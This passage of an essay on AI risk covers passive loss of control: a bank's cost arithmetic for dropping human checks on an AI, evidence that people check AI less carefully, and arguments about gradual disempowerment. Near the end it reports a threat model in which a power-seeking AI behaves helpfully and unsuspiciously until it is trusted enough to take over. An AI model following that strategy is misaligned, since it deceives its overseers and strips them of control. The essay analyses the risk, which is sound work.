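People can also lose control without a contest. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) calls this passive loss of control. It happens when people give important decisions to AI systems that are too opaque, complex or fast for anyone to check, or when they stop checking because they trust the systems and nobody requires checks.

An AI doesn't have to be better than the person it replaces for this to happen. Suppose a bank pays an employee $50 to assess a loan, the employee makes a mistake 2 percent of the time, and each mistake costs the bank $1,000. The average cost per loan is then $70. With an AI that costs $1 per loan and makes mistakes 5 percent of the time, the average is $51, so the bank saves money by switching even though the AI makes more mistakes.

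At first the bank has reason to keep someone checking the AI. If a check costs $25 and catches four mistakes in five, it lowers the cost per loan from $51 to $36. Now suppose the AI improves until its error rate is 2 percent, the same as the employee's. A loan then costs $21 without the check and $30 with it, so the bank stops checking the AI's decisions, even though the AI has never been more accurate than the employee.

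In this case, the AI is compared with one worker doing one task at a given price, which is the easiest standard for it to beat. The bank doesn't need its AI to plan holidays or write novels.

People also check less carefully than such a calculation assumes. Bengio and colleagues describe an experiment in which 2,784 people labelled data with an AI's help. They were less likely to correct its errors when correcting took extra effort, or when they already had a good opinion of AI. People may also lose the skills they need to check. In a study of clinicians, the ability to find tumours without AI was about 6 percent lower three months after AI support was introduced. That is a small drop from one study, but clinicians need this ability to notice when the AI is wrong.

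Hendrycks, who led the scored definition of AGI, describes with Schmidt and Wang in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) how this could spread through an economy. Each step toward automation saves time or money, and competitors who don't take it fall behind. Eventually people depend on automated processes that they can't easily undo and no longer have the skills to run.

People can delegate a decision without losing control of it. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that people routinely delegate while keeping the means to change the objectives, the rules and who has authority. A parliament that lets a central bank set interest rates can take the power back by passing a law. People are permanently disempowered only if they lose both their influence and any realistic way of restoring it. The bank in the example could rehire its assessors next year, so it has not been permanently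 disempowered.

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, explain how replacing human workers with AI might become hard to reverse. They argue that economies and states serve people fairly well partly because they need people. About 60 percent of American national income goes to workers, who spend it on what they want, and governments depend on taxes from their citizens' work. A state that lived mainly on taxes from AI profits would have less reason to listen to its citizens. Companies that had gained from automation could use their wealth to influence laws and culture, which would make it harder for voters to reverse the change. All of this could happen even if AI systems didn't seek power or improve suddenly.

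Their argument still requires AI to be widely capable. They expect machines to become more competitive than people in almost all roles in society, including companionship. This is weaker than superiority at everything, because machines can also be competitive by being cheaper or faster. But if AI remained unusable for a large share of important work, people would keep jobs that the economy needed, and with them some bargaining power. So no single decision on the passive route requires AI to be superior overall, but AI would have to be adequate at a wide range of work before the loss could become general and permanent.

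The gradual scenario also requires people to go along with it. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), which criticises such scenarios, including the one by Kulveit and colleagues, points to a version in which AI runs society and nobody challenges it. Workers, voters and courts often do challenge automation. Kulveit and colleagues had already argued that people may fail to coordinate because economic, political and cultural pressures would all push in the same direction. Which side is right depends more on politics than on how intelligent the machines are.

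The passive route can also make a takeover possible. Karnofsky said in 2025 that an AI that wanted power might be best off doing nothing suspicious and being as helpful as possible, because people would put it in charge of more and more. Until it tried to take over, its overseers would have almost no evidence of bad behaviour. To get that far, it would need only patience and an understanding of its situation.

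### Better at every test, with no means to act

The opposite of the bank's AI would be a system that scores higher than any person on every test, including planning and persuasion, but that its owners keep on a computer with no network connection. It only answers "true" or "false" to mathematical statements, and a separate program checks the proof behind each answer before anyone sees it. This system would rank above humans under every rule for combining scores, but it would control nothing, and someone could switch it off at any time.

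One of Bengio's three conditions for danger is the means to act on the world, which the sealed system almost entirely lacks. Genewein and colleagues write that even a superintelligence would be "neither omniscient nor omnipotent".

This case shows that greater intelligence is not enough for control, but owners are unlikely to run an expensive machine this way. If they let it write sentences, it can try to persuade them, and if they connect it to a laboratory or a bank account, it can act directly. Each connection makes the system more useful, so a competitor that allows one more will have the better product.
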